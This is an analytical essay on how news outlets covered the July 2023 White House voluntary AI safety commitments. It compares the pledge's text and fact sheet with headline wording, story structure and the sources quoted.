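# Press reception of the July 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments

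## What seven companies promised in July 2023 and how the White House briefed the press

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) had made eight voluntary commitments on the safety, security and trustworthiness of their systems. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the administration presented the commitments as a stopgap while it and Congress worked on binding rules.

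Most people who knew about the commitments learned of them from the news. A reporter with a few hundred words had to decide whether to lead with the fact that seven rivals had agreed to let outsiders test their systems, or that a company would face no penalty for backing out. Judging how well journalists chose requires knowing what the companies signed and what the White House gave reporters.

CNN's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (2023) reported that the companies and the White House had been negotiating the deal since May, when a group of AI executives met Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris. Officials also asked AI safety and ethics experts outside the industry for advice.

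### The eight promises

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and OpenAI posted the same wording on its site as *Moving AI governance forward*. The companies' promises are paraphrased below.

1. **Red-teaming.** They will test their models by trying to make them fail or cause harm, using both their own staff and independent experts. The testers are to look at whether a model could help someone build biological, chemical or radiological weapons or break into computers, whether it can control physical systems or copy itself, and whether it discriminates.
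2. **Sharing information.** They will set up or join a forum for exchanging safety standards and news of emerging dangers, including attempts to get round safeguards. They will work with governments, academics and civil society "as appropriate".
3. **Guarding model weights.** Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them has the model. The companies will store unreleased weights securely, limit access to staff who need it, and watch for insiders who might leak them.
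4. **Rewarding people who find flaws.** They will offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report unsafe behaviour responsibly, or add AI systems to the bug bounty programmes they already run.
5. **Marking AI-made audio and images.** They will develop watermarks, or records of a file's origin, so that people can tell when a system made a sound, picture or video, and they will provide tools for checking whether a given file came from their system. Text is not covered, and neither is anything easy to tell from reality, such as the stock voice of an AI assistant.
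6. **Publishing reports.** For each significant new model they release, they will describe what it can do, where it fails, which uses suit it and which do not, and what the safety tests found. They may hold back findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish.
7. **Research on harm to society.** They will give priority to research on bias, discrimination and privacy, support their trust and safety teams, and protect children.
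8. **AI for public problems.** They will support work on systems that help with climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats, and will back education and training.

Some of these promises are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can see whether Google runs a bounty programme or whether a report came out with a new model, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has given "priority" to research on bias, because the text sets no budget or headcount to compare against. The fifth promise also has a loophole, because it binds only systems that a company introduces after it has finished developing its watermark, and the text sets no deadline for finishing.

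### Which models the text covered

A short clause headed "Scope" limits the commitments more than anything in the list. Where a promise mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models (those that produce text, images or other content) "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

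Five of the eight promises, those on red-teaming, weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports, refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". These are also the most specific promises. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), told its readers that the commitments would cover only the next generation of models. On the day of the announcement, the most specific promises therefore applied to no product that anyone could use. Tim Fist (2023), a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that a company could release a new system as capable as GPT-4 without any obligation under the pledge.

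There was a case for drawing the line there. The most worrying dangers on the red-teaming list, such as help with weapons or self-copying, are likelier in stronger models than in weaker ones, and Fist agreed that models beyond the frontier were an important category to regulate. But bias and convincing fake pictures were already problems with the systems people had. The clause also supplied no test of what "overall more powerful" meant, which left the judgement to the companies. (The version signed in September measured each company against its own best model, as the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) shows.)

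### What the text left out

The companies were to start "immediately", but the document sets no deadlines for finishing, contains no penalties, and appoints nobody to check whether they comply. Axios, in *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023), found no standard for deciding whether a company had kept its word, and the White House could not tell Axios reporters when companies would report on themselves or when anyone else would check. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would carry it out.

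Officials acknowledged to CNN that no mechanism existed to make the companies comply and that some of the promises lacked specifics. But Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce the commitments, then added that legislation was needed. Michigan Public carried the interview as *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). NPR's reporter pointed out that there was no exact outline of how the White House would hold a company to account.

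The commitments were voluntary, but breaking them could in theory have legal consequences. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers explained that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and that it had previously treated broken public promises as a possible case of them. A company that announced a commitment and then ignored it might therefore face action by the agency. The risk is modest where the promise is to "prioritise" or "work toward" something, because the agency would first have to establish what the company had failed to do.

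The companies also said they intended the promises to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House wrote in the same document that the commitments were "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The pledge was therefore meant to be temporary, but it had no end date if Congress never acted and no procedure for a company that wanted to leave.

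### The fact sheet

Reporters also had a shorter and friendlier fact sheet, reproduced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It described each promise in a few sentences, alongside the administration's other work on AI, including research institutes and an executive order then in preparation. It also named 20 countries that the administration had consulted.

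The White House fact sheet was broader than the full text of the commitments. The White House left out the clauses on the promises' scope and duration. In the fact sheet, the companies commit to testing "their AI systems before their release", but the full text limits this promise to models beyond the existing frontier. They also commit to letting users know when "content" is AI-generated, where the full text has "audio or visual content". A journalist who worked only from the fact sheet could report it accurately and still overstate what the companies had promised.

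### The Thursday call

The White House briefed reporters by telephone on Thursday 20 July, the day before the announcement. Roll Call's *Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says* (2023) reports that an official, speaking "on the condition of anonymity", named the seven companies and previewed the executive order. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reports that the official said the commitments would, in some cases, change what the companies were already doing.

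No transcript of that call appears to be public. The White House did publish one of a different call, held in May 2023 on the evening before Harris met four AI chief executives, and it shows how such briefings ran. A press officer first explained the rules. The call was on background, meaning reporters could attribute what they heard only to "a senior administration official". They already had a fact sheet, but both it and the official's remarks were under embargo, an agreement not to publish them before 5 a.m. the next day. The official summarised the announcement and took questions from eleven reporters, and the call lasted 23 minutes.

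Reporters asked some pointed questions. Cat Zakrzewski asked whether the administration trusted the companies to check their own products, given Silicon Valley's record with social media. The official replied that the companies had "an important responsibility" and that the next day's meeting would cover how they meant to fulfil their pledges. The published transcript still gives a bracketed job description in place of the official's name.

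Whether the July call ran under the same embargo can only be inferred. Fortune carried an Associated Press story, *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), time-stamped 5:42 on Friday morning, more than seven hours before Biden spoke. That time is consistent with a 5 a.m. release but does not prove one. The NPR story also described the president's remarks in the future tense. The first coverage was therefore based on the call, the documents and separate interviews, not on anything that happened at the White House on Friday.

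### Friday at the White House

President Biden spoke from 1:18 to 1:24 p.m., according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He told the executives around him that the commitments were "real" and "concrete" and would help the industry meet its obligation to Americans. He then called them "a promising step" and said that managing the risks of AI would take new laws, regulations and oversight. He cited social media as an example of the harm powerful technology can do without safeguards.

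Only a small group of journalists, the pool, covers an event like this from inside the room, and one of them sends notes to everyone else. David Smith of *The Guardian* recorded in *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023* that a reporter jokingly asked the executives whether they were real or AI, and that Biden walked in with "I'm the AI." Biden left without taking questions. Kelly O'Donnell of NBC News called out the only one, about Chinese hacking of cabinet officials. Reporters who wanted to ask about enforcement had to do so on the Thursday call or in an interview.

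The White House guest list in the pool notes described Kent Walker as "President of Google" and Nick Clegg as "President of Meta". Both men were presidents of global affairs, the title that the Office of the Federal Register gave them in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Axios and FedScoop used the same short titles as the guest list. The match suggests a common source, though the outlets may have abbreviated the titles themselves.

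### The phrases the White House supplied

Several phrases that recur in the coverage have a traceable origin. "Critical step" comes from the fact sheet, where it appears in both the subheading and the text. An AFP story that SecurityWeek ran as *Tech Titans Promise Watermarks to Expose AI Creations* quoted the whole sentence containing the phrase, as did the German broadcaster DW in *AI: White House says tech giants agrees to watermark content* (2023). The full text of the commitments, which the White House released the same day, has the more modest "important first step", so reporters could find either description in an official document.

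"Secured" is another word from the fact sheet. In the fact sheet's title, the administration "secures" commitments from the companies, and O'Brien and Miller used the verb in their second sentence. It presents the government as having obtained something from the companies, although they had helped write the commitments they signed.

Roll Call reported that the phrase "pushing the envelope" came from the Thursday call. ABC News gave a longer version in a story on the Good Morning America site, *Biden White House, tech companies launch new safeguards around emerging AI technology* (2023), which said the steps were "pushing the envelope on what companies are doing". The factual claim that the pledge went beyond existing practice was only partly right. Officials conceded to CNN that some companies had already put some of the commitments into effect. According to CNN, the new part was that all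 seven had agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

The wording on the press call could also be stronger than in the fact sheet. The Washington Examiner reported in *Leading tech companies give White House commitment on AI safety guardrails* (2023) that an official on the call said the White House was "holding the industry to the highest standards". In the fact sheet, the administration is only "encouraging" the industry to uphold those standards.

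Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) appeared 38 minutes after Biden stopped speaking and quoted his description of the commitments as "real" and "concrete". Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran AI policy, more modestly described them to CNN as a "bridge" to regulation. A reporter who quotes such phrases and names the speaker does not necessarily agree with them, but one who uses the same words in their own voice adopts the White House's claim.

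### Two ways to frame the same pledge

Framing is the choice of which facts a report puts first and which words it uses, so that one reading of an event comes more easily than another. Take two invented headlines:

> White House wins AI safety promises from seven tech giants

> Tech giants face no penalty for breaking new AI promises

Both are fair to the text, apart from the unlikely possibility of action by the Federal Trade Commission. The first is an example of achievement framing, which presents the pledge as a success for the White House or a step that makes AI safer. The second is an example of limits framing, which presents it mainly as voluntary, unenforceable, vague or already common practice. A reader who saw only the first might think the government had dealt with the problem, while one who saw only the second would not learn that the companies had agreed to outside testing.

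The word "voluntary" doesn't reliably show which framing an article uses, because the White House put it in the title of its own fact sheet and it can appear in a headline about a success. An article could also emphasize the pledge's limits without quoting a critic, since Biden himself called for new laws and his officials said unprompted that they could not enforce the pledge. Reporters could therefore have written either kind of headline using only White House sources.

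## How headlines of 21 and 22 July 2023 presented the pledge

If journalists oversold the pledge, the overselling is most likely to appear in the headlines. The editor who writes a headline has ten or fifteen words, wants people to click, and often did not report the story. *Framing the News* (2023), an analysis of 1,786 European headlines about opposition to Covid-19 vaccines, studied headlines in their own right because many people read nothing else or use the headline to decide whether to read on.

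In a sample of 29 headlines from 21 and 22 July 2023, most simply stated that some companies had agreed to something. None used the words "breakthrough", "historic" or "landmark". The problem was how editors described the commitments. Their most common word was "safeguards", which appeared in 11 headlines, and only five headlines mentioned that the promises were voluntary.

### Twenty-nine headlines

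The sample consists of news organisations' headlines for their reports of the announcement, with the wording confirmed on the outlet's own site, in a reprint or in another site's listing. It excludes company blog posts, social media posts, law firms' client notes, and headlines that aggregators wrote for their own summaries, such as AllSides' *AI Companies Commit to Safeguards During White House Visit*. A headline that several outlets ran unchanged counts once. If an outlet reprinted a story under a new headline, that headline also counts, because a different editor chose it.

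Five of the headlines are for the same Associated Press story, and two are for the same Washington Post story. Two more come from Bloomberg and two from ABC News. The other 18 come from AFP, Axios, CBS, CNN, DW, FedScoop, Forbes, NPR, PC Gamer, Reuters, Roll Call, Silicon Republic, TechCrunch, TechRadar, Voice of America, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Examiner and the New York Times (in a reprint).

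The coding covers four questions. "Who acts" means whoever performs the main action, ignoring attributions such as "White House says". The verb is the one that describes what happened to the pledge. A headline counts as stating a weakness only if it mentions a limit such as the lack of penalties. The word "voluntary" is not enough, since the White House used it too.

| Question | Answer | Headlines (of 29) |
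|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The companies | 24 |
| | The White House | 2 |
| | Both | 3 |
| Which verb? | Agree | 9 |
| | Commit | 3 |
| | Sign | 3 |
| | Pledge | 2 |
| | Promise | 2 |
| | Make (a pledge or commitments) | 2 |
| | Unveil | 2 |
| | Another verb, used once | 6 |
| "Voluntary" or "voluntarily"? | Yes | 5 |
| A stated weakness? | Yes | 1 |

This is a convenience sample, so the shares can't be generalised to the press as a whole. It is entirely in English and mostly American, over-represents stories that are still online or that other outlets reprinted, and includes no print front pages. Editors also rewrite headlines during the day, and a web page usually preserves only one version. The count excludes CNBC, the BBC and the trade site CMSWire because the exact wording of their headlines is unconfirmed.

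The Associated Press also has a large effect on these counts. Counting each story once, under its original publisher's headline, leaves 24 headlines. The number using "agree" then falls from nine to six, the number with the White House as sole actor falls from two to one, and the number containing "voluntary" stays at five.

STV, DW and the trade site Data Center Knowledge left "voluntary" out of the headline but put it in the subheading directly below. Readers who opened the article would have seen the word at once, but those scrolling through search results might have missed it.

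### One story under five headlines

The Associated Press (AP) sells its stories to other outlets, which can write their own headlines. The headlines on its pledge story therefore show how different editors presented nearly identical text.

AllSides kept the Associated Press headline, *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*, which ends with "set by the White House". The word "set" suggests that the government wrote the standard, although the companies had spent weeks negotiating the text and were free to abandon it. STV News, a Scottish broadcaster, dropped that ending in *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other firms agree to AI safeguards*. C4ISRNET, which covers military technology, ran the Associated Press report under a shorter headline, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards*, which attributed the safeguards to the president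 personally.

PBS instead made the government the only actor. In its headline for the story by O'Brien and Miller, the White House "sets AI safeguard agreements" with the companies. Fortune went furthest, with a headline on the Associated Press text that had the companies agreeing to follow "A.I. safety rules brokered by the Biden administration". The word "rules" implies that someone can enforce them, and nobody had that power here. In the story itself, the reporters called the promises "safeguards" and "voluntary commitments".

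The phrase "voluntary commitments" appeared in the second sentence of the story, but none of the five editors used it in the headline. Fortune can't have left it out for lack of space, since its headline runs to 19 words. CBS News included the word "voluntary" in an eight-word headline, *AI companies agree to voluntary safeguards, Biden announces*.

### What "agree" and "safeguards" suggest

Seven of the 29 headlines describe companies as agreeing to safeguards, and the BBC used the same two words, "agree" and "safeguards", in its headline for a report by its journalist Shiona McCallum. Neither word is false, but together they can suggest binding rules, which no editor claimed existed.

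"Agree" can describe friends planning lunch or a borrower accepting the terms of a loan. In business and political news, it usually describes mergers, court settlements and ceasefires, where each side takes on obligations and can respond if the other breaches them. It also implies that somebody else proposed the terms, so a reader who learns that Google has agreed to safeguards may well picture officials drafting them and Google giving way. "Promise" would have been about as short, and readers understand that a promise can be broken.

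"Safeguards", by contrast, describes the pledge by its hoped-for result. The companies offered a list of things they would do, such as testing future models and developing watermarks. Calling these things safeguards implies that they work before anyone has built them. The word also fits some of the eight promises badly. Using AI to detect cancer early, for example, doesn't guard against anything AI might do.

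The effect is stronger with verbs used for product launches, because things that people unveil or launch are normally finished. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Meta, Others to Unveil AI Safeguards Amid Biden Push* (2023) appeared on Friday morning, and the outlet's headline that afternoon also had the firms unveiling safeguards. ABC's text story on the Good Morning America site had the White House and the companies "launch new safeguards". "New" was also an overstatement, since some companies were already doing part of what they pledged.

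Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, ran the headline *AI Firms Strike Deal With White House on Safety Guidelines* (2023). "Deal" sounds binding, but "guidelines" softens that impression. This wording is closer to the truth than "rules" because the commitments were voluntary.

The word "voluntary" removed most of the ambiguity. Besides the CBS headline, *Leading AI companies have agreed to voluntary safeguards* (2023), an ABC video from Good Morning America, includes it. The title of the White House fact sheet also includes it, but uses neither "agree" nor "safeguards". The government's publicity was therefore more informative than 24 of the 29 headlines about whether the companies had to do any of this, the point that mattered most to an ordinary reader.

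It is unknown how much the wording misled readers. The argument about "agree" and "safeguards" is based on how people ordinarily use those words, and nobody seems to have asked readers in July 2023 what they took the headlines to mean. Some will have assumed that a pledge between companies and politicians was unenforceable, whatever the wording.

### Who got the credit

The companies perform the action in 24 of the 29 headlines, and the White House alone does so in two. These counts understate the government's presence, because the White House, Biden or "the President" appears in 23 of the headlines, often in a phrase that explains why the companies acted.

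Axios gave the administration the most direct credit, with "White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge". "Gets" implies persuasion, perhaps against some reluctance. CNBC used the fact sheet's verb, "secure", to describe how the White House obtained the promises. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran the New York Times story as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, which presents the companies as agreeing, but only after the White House pushed them.

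These headlines are the clearest cases of achievement framing, though the framing is modest. An editor who writes that the White House "gets" a pledge credits officials with a political success without claiming that AI is now safe. The suggestion of pressure has some basis, since the companies signed after about two months of talks and while the administration was preparing an executive order. But several of the companies had publicly asked for regulation, and the pledge suited both sides, so it required less pressure than these headlines imply.

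Other editors favored neither side. In NPR's headline, as Michigan Public carried it, the White House and the companies both "release commitments". This is accurate but a little odd, because only the companies had committed to anything.

The Wall Street Journal kept its distance by attributing the news to officials in its headline, *White House Says Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft Agree to AI Safeguards* (Siddiqui and Seetharaman, 2023). Five other headlines in the sample do something similar, with "White House says", "Biden announces" or just "White House" at the end. This kind of attribution shows where the news came from but doesn't warn readers that the promises are weak, and some readers may take it as official confirmation. The Journal's reporters gave that warning in the fourth paragraph, where they wrote that the commitments had no enforcement mechanisms and largely matched what the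 companies already did or had promised.

### Why so many headlines were about watermarks

Six headlines in the sample singled out one of the eight promises, five of them the promise to mark AI-made content.

Two of the five headlines came from news agencies. Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content for safety* ran in the Malaysian newspaper The Star and the Indian newspaper The Tribune. The Star and SecurityWeek both ran AFP's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations*. DW, whose story drew on Reuters, AFP and the AP, reduced the announcement to an agreement to "watermark content". The Irish technology site Silicon Republic published *Major AI makers commit to watermark their content* (2023), and The Washington Post published *Top tech firms sign White House pledge to identify AI-generated images* (2023).

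CNN was the exception. It led with outside testing, which was what the pledge had changed. No headline in the sample mentions protecting model weights or rewarding people who find flaws.

Editors probably put watermarks in headlines because readers could picture them. Fake images were also in the news. Siddiqui and Seetharaman recalled a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon that had spread online in late May and briefly moved the stock market, and DW and McCallum mentioned fears about disinformation in the 2024 presidential election. Watermarks are also easier to explain than the theft of model weights. Outlets in many places republish agency copy, so one editor's choice at Reuters or AFP could shape headlines in several countries.

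The watermark headlines were specific but often wrong about the details. The promise left out text, but Reuters used "AI content" in its headline, which would normally include text, and DW explicitly listed text in its subheading. The Post's "AI-generated images" was the closest to what the companies had signed, though the article also included text among the things they would mark.

The phrase "pledge to watermark" also leaves out the development stage, which had no deadline, and makes it sound as though labels would soon appear on everything.

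AFP's "expose" also overstated what the technology could do. A watermark helps only if the company running the image generator adds one and nobody removes it, and someone making a fake photograph to deceive voters would have little reason to leave it on. Siddiqui and Seetharaman reported that not every generator added a watermark and that existing ones were easy to remove. OpenAI put a coloured watermark at the bottom of DALL-E images, but its content policy allowed users to delete it, and people had posted instructions on Reddit.

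The promise a headline featured also affected what kind of event this seemed to be. A headline about watermarks made the pledge look like a labelling scheme for consumers. It left out testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, which came first in the companies' own text. Data Center Knowledge avoided this when it reprinted The Washington Post's article as *Top Tech Firms Sign White House Pledge To Mitigate AI Risks* (2023). That headline covered all eight promises, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about any of them.

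### Where editors showed doubt

Only one headline in the sample states a weakness outright. The consumer technology site TechRadar followed "AI companies voluntarily commit to better safety and transparency" with "but can ignore pledges if they want". This was right, apart from the slim chance that the Federal Trade Commission would act against a company that ignored its pledges.

TechRadar's headline also shows that an editor could include both the pledge's achievement and its limits. The first half of the headline was favorable to the White House.

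Two outlets, TechCrunch and Forbes, put "voluntary" in quotation marks. TechCrunch's headline was *Top AI companies visit the White House to make ‘voluntary’ safety commitments* (2023), and AllSides preserves Forbes's as *Tech Giants Make ‘Voluntary’ Pledge To Develop Responsible AI*. The quotation marks are hard to interpret. They may only show that the word is the White House's, or they may signal doubt, either that the companies had a real choice or that a voluntary pledge is much of a pledge.

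The articles help to show what the quotation marks meant. Forbes used "voluntary" without them in its first sentence and added them in the second when it reported what the White House had said, which looks like plain quotation. TechCrunch called the practices "purely voluntary" and then suggested that the threat of an executive order was there to encourage compliance. The marks in its headline are therefore probably somewhat ironic, implying that the government was pressing the companies to comply. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have taken them as a jibe at the companies instead.

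The computer games magazine PC Gamer ran the headline *Leading AI companies promise the President they will behave, honest*, with the subheading "We won't kill everyone, scout's honour!" The headline isn't coded as stating a weakness, because it contains nothing about penalties or vagueness. It still conveys distrust by making the executives sound like schoolboys. The article is kinder than its headline. Its writer found the list of promises "sensible and comprehensive" and welcomed the companies' signing, but predicted trouble once a promise conflicted with a profitable product.

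CMSWire, which covers marketing and customer-service technology, used the most celebratory wording. It called the companies "Biden's Magnificent Seven", after the film about seven gunmen who defend a village. Even this is closer to a pun on the number of companies than to a claim about safety.

Stronger praise tended to appear below the headline. Silicon Republic opened its article by calling the pledge "a big win" for the administration's efforts to regulate AI. In a later version of the Post's story, Zakrzewski (2023) described the announcement as the White House's "most ambitious step to date" on the risks of AI. Both descriptions are about politics, and the Post's could be true even of a weak agreement if the earlier steps had been weaker.

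### How the headlines compare with other AI news of 2023

No published study seems to have examined how the press covered the July pledge. Research on AI news from the same period gives some idea of what editors were used to writing.

The closest comparison is Roe and Perkins (2023), *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, which collected 671 headlines about AI from UK news outlets between January and May 2023. It sorted them by themes found in the headlines themselves rather than by fixed categories. The largest group, 248 headlines or 37%, warned of what the study called "impending danger", such as job losses or the destruction of humanity. Another 173 explained what AI was or reported a new product or feature without taking a side. Only 89 described something useful that AI could do. The themes varied little with the newspapers' politics, and the number of headlines grew from 38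 in January to 195 in May.

The pledge headlines look calm by comparison, and nearly all of them would probably belong in the neutral, informative group. PC Gamer's joke about not killing everyone makes sense only because readers had seen headlines about annihilation all spring. Those headlines may also have made the word "safeguards" more reassuring, though that is a guess. The comparison is loose because Roe and Perkins studied headlines from another country, stopped collecting them on 30 May and had no category for government announcements.

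*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) also ends before the pledge, as it analysed 5,846 articles from the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI from January 2022 to July 2025 and picked out peaks in January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024. July 2023 isn't among them, which suggests that the pledge was a sizeable story for a day or two but not one of the moments when AI dominated the news.

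João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's summary of their findings, *Less hype, more drama*, reports that the three papers hyped AI less than critics had assumed. Their journalists tended to treat the technology as unavoidable but its consequences as open, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over the outcome. Magalhães thinks this still served the large technology companies, because it left little room for people who wanted to resist the technology altogether. The headline "7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House" fits this pattern well. It describes a contest between government and industry over how to manage AI, without suggesting that anyone might decline to build it.

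Roe and Perkins also repeat J. Scott Brennen's explanation, from an earlier study of British coverage, that headlines about AI products are bland because newsrooms have fewer specialist reporters and so rely on press releases. This can't fully explain the headlines about the pledge, because an editor who had copied the title of the White House's press release would have kept the word "voluntary".

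## What the news reports said below their headlines

Most news stories on 21 July reported that the pledge had limits, some almost immediately and others near the end. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press wrote in their second paragraph that it was unclear who would audit the companies. The New York Times first mentioned limits around its eleventh paragraph, reporting that government regulators would not enforce the promises. The BBC's report didn't mention the pledge's limits.

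The order of information in these reports matters because news writers put what they consider most important first, and editors short of space cut from the bottom. Many readers also stop partway, sometimes because the rest requires a subscription. On the website of the Malaysian newspaper The Star, a subscription offer follows the second paragraph of the Reuters story, so readers without a subscription learn only that the companies made voluntary commitments and that Biden found them promising but incomplete.

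The word "voluntary", missing from most headlines, usually appeared early in the text. It was in the first sentence of the stories by Reuters, CBS News and The Washington Post, and in the second paragraph of those by the Associated Press and NPR. The exception was McCallum's report for the BBC, which Radio New Zealand republished. It first used the word in the 15th of 18 paragraphs, not counting a bulleted list. By then it had described an "agreement signed on Friday" and listed what the companies had agreed to do, so a reader could easily have thought the agreement was binding.

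### How far down the limits came

The table below gives the paragraph in which each report first mentions a limit of the commitments. A limit means that nobody would check or enforce the promises, that they were vague or covered little, that companies might not keep them, or that a promised measure might not work. The word "voluntary" and Biden's remark that there was more work to do don't count, because both came from the White House.

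The table also counts voices, meaning people and organisations the reporter quoted or paraphrased. Biden counts separately from the White House, trade groups count as companies, and a critic is someone outside government and industry who finds fault with the pledge.

| Report | First limit, by paragraph | Officials | Companies | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, morning | 2: no named auditor | 3 | 1 | 1 |
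| Associated Press, 22 July | 2: no named auditor | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| NPR, via Michigan Public | 4: no outline for holding companies to account | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| CBS News | 6: pledges "broad" and open to interpretation | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DW | 6: tech companies often break such pledges | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reuters, via iTnews Asia | 16: unclear how watermarks would show | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| BBC, by McCallum | None | 3 | 2 | 0 |

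The Wall Street Journal reported in its fourth paragraph that the commitments had no enforcement mechanisms, putting its criticism higher in the story than most outlets did. The New York Times put its criticism lower than most but was blunter, calling the promises "largely the lowest common denominator". The Associated Press wrote nothing that harsh in its own voice.

The full text gives some support to that judgement. The White House document allowed individual companies to "make additional commitments beyond those included here", and Microsoft did so the same day. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in a blog post that the company would go beyond the pledge, for instance by supporting a licensing system for highly capable models. A list that seven rivals all sign is likely to include only what the least willing of them will accept.

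Still, the Times's placement of the enforcement problem is hard to defend. Whether anyone could make the companies comply was basic information about the announcement, and it takes one clause to explain. O'Brien and Miller put that clause at the end of a sentence about outside oversight. It stayed in each of four versions of their story, from the early morning of 21 July to the next day's newspapers, so editors could remove it only by cutting the story heavily.

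*White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*, published by the technology news site VentureBeat, had a subheading stating that the commitments were not enforceable. The subheading was not at the top of the article, but someone skimming would have seen it. The next sentence said that the commitments "of course" created no new regulation, which suggests that the writer expected readers to know this already.

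NPR's listeners heard about the limits sooner than its readers did. In *Biden and tech leaders announce commitments to manage artificial intelligence* (Shivaram, 2023), host Ailsa Chang played a clip of Biden calling the commitments "real" and "concrete". She then said that the agreements would take effect immediately, "but there are limits on what they can actually accomplish". This was a fair use of the clip, since listeners heard the claim and the reservation within seconds of each other.

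NPR's written story was also one of the few to question the outside testing that other reporters treated as settled. It gave one example, a public test of systems from Google, OpenAI and others at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas that August. Beyond that, it noted, it was unclear who the outside testers would be or how they would be chosen. The example did not clearly match the pledge, which covered models stronger than any on the market. NPR's report did not suggest that the companies would bring such models to Las Vegas.

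### Who spoke, and for whom

The six news organisations in the table quoted or paraphrased 25 sources, counting only the later Associated Press version. Sixteen were officials, five were companies and four were critics, so readers mostly heard officials' accounts of the pledge. The figures don't measure how favourable those accounts were. Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, is counted as an official, and he told CBS News that the commitments were a step in the right direction but that the country also needed "some degree of regulation".

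The reports quoted so few critics that the same people kept reappearing. James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children's use of media and technology, said in a written statement that many tech companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". The Associated Press used the statement on Friday morning, DW repeated the line from news agency copy, and The Washington Post also quoted Steyer. Both the Times and VentureBeat quoted Paul Barrett, the deputy director of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

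Steyer's statement was also friendlier than many readers would have guessed. Global Relay, a compliance news service, reported that Common Sense Media had first commended the White House for taking steps towards AI guardrails and then given its warning. DW included both the praise and the warning, although it wrongly described the pledge as an "agreement to regulate AI technology". The Associated Press quoted only the warning. The cut was fair enough, since the AP introduced Steyer as one of the advocates who thought Biden's move was a start, but it made one of the day's most widely quoted critics sound more hostile than he was.

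NPR's two critics, both professors, raised a different objection. Ifeoma Ajunwa, who studies technology and work at Emory University's law school, was disappointed that people with a financial stake in AI had been at the forefront of the White House's announcements. She told NPR that officials should invite corporate leaders to take part, "but they should not be leading the conversation". In the same story, NPR reported that the White House had also held listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders, which weakens the objection a little, although those groups had no document to sign.

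Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR he worried that established firms could "kind of game it to benefit them" while newcomers had no say. This objection fits a law better than a voluntary pledge, because a start-up in July 2023 could decline to sign, and few could build models powerful enough for the most specific promises to apply. It would matter much more if Congress later turned the seven companies' list into legal requirements. O'Brien and Miller raised the same worry about regulation rather than the pledge.

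Ajunwa and Menaldo questioned who wrote the promises, while Steyer doubted that companies would keep them. Hardly any critic in these stories examined the promises one by one. For example, no one outside the companies discussed whether the red-teaming list covered the right dangers or whether watermarks worked. Reporters were on deadline and the full text was new, so a quick reaction from someone with long-held views on tech companies was easier to get than a close reading.

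Company executives' comments varied, and their tone depended partly on where they made them. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Inflection, told the Associated Press after the meeting that it was "a big deal" to bring all the laboratories together. On Twitter, as VentureBeat reported, he called the announcement a "small but positive first step". The remarks don't contradict each other, since the first was about bringing rivals together and the second about what they agreed to. But the two stories would have given readers different impressions of how highly Inflection, one of the signatories, regarded its own commitments.

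Other executives stayed close to the official wording. Nick Clegg of Meta told Bloomberg Government that the commitments were an "important first step", a phrase from the document his company had signed. Reuters, in the later version of its report, quoted a Microsoft blog post that praised the president's leadership and the "concrete steps" that would make AI safer. Clegg was less scripted with the BBC, saying that the "hype has somewhat run ahead of the technology". The remark seems odd from a company promising to guard against self-copying software, but McCallum used it as a general comment on AI and didn't connect it to that promise.

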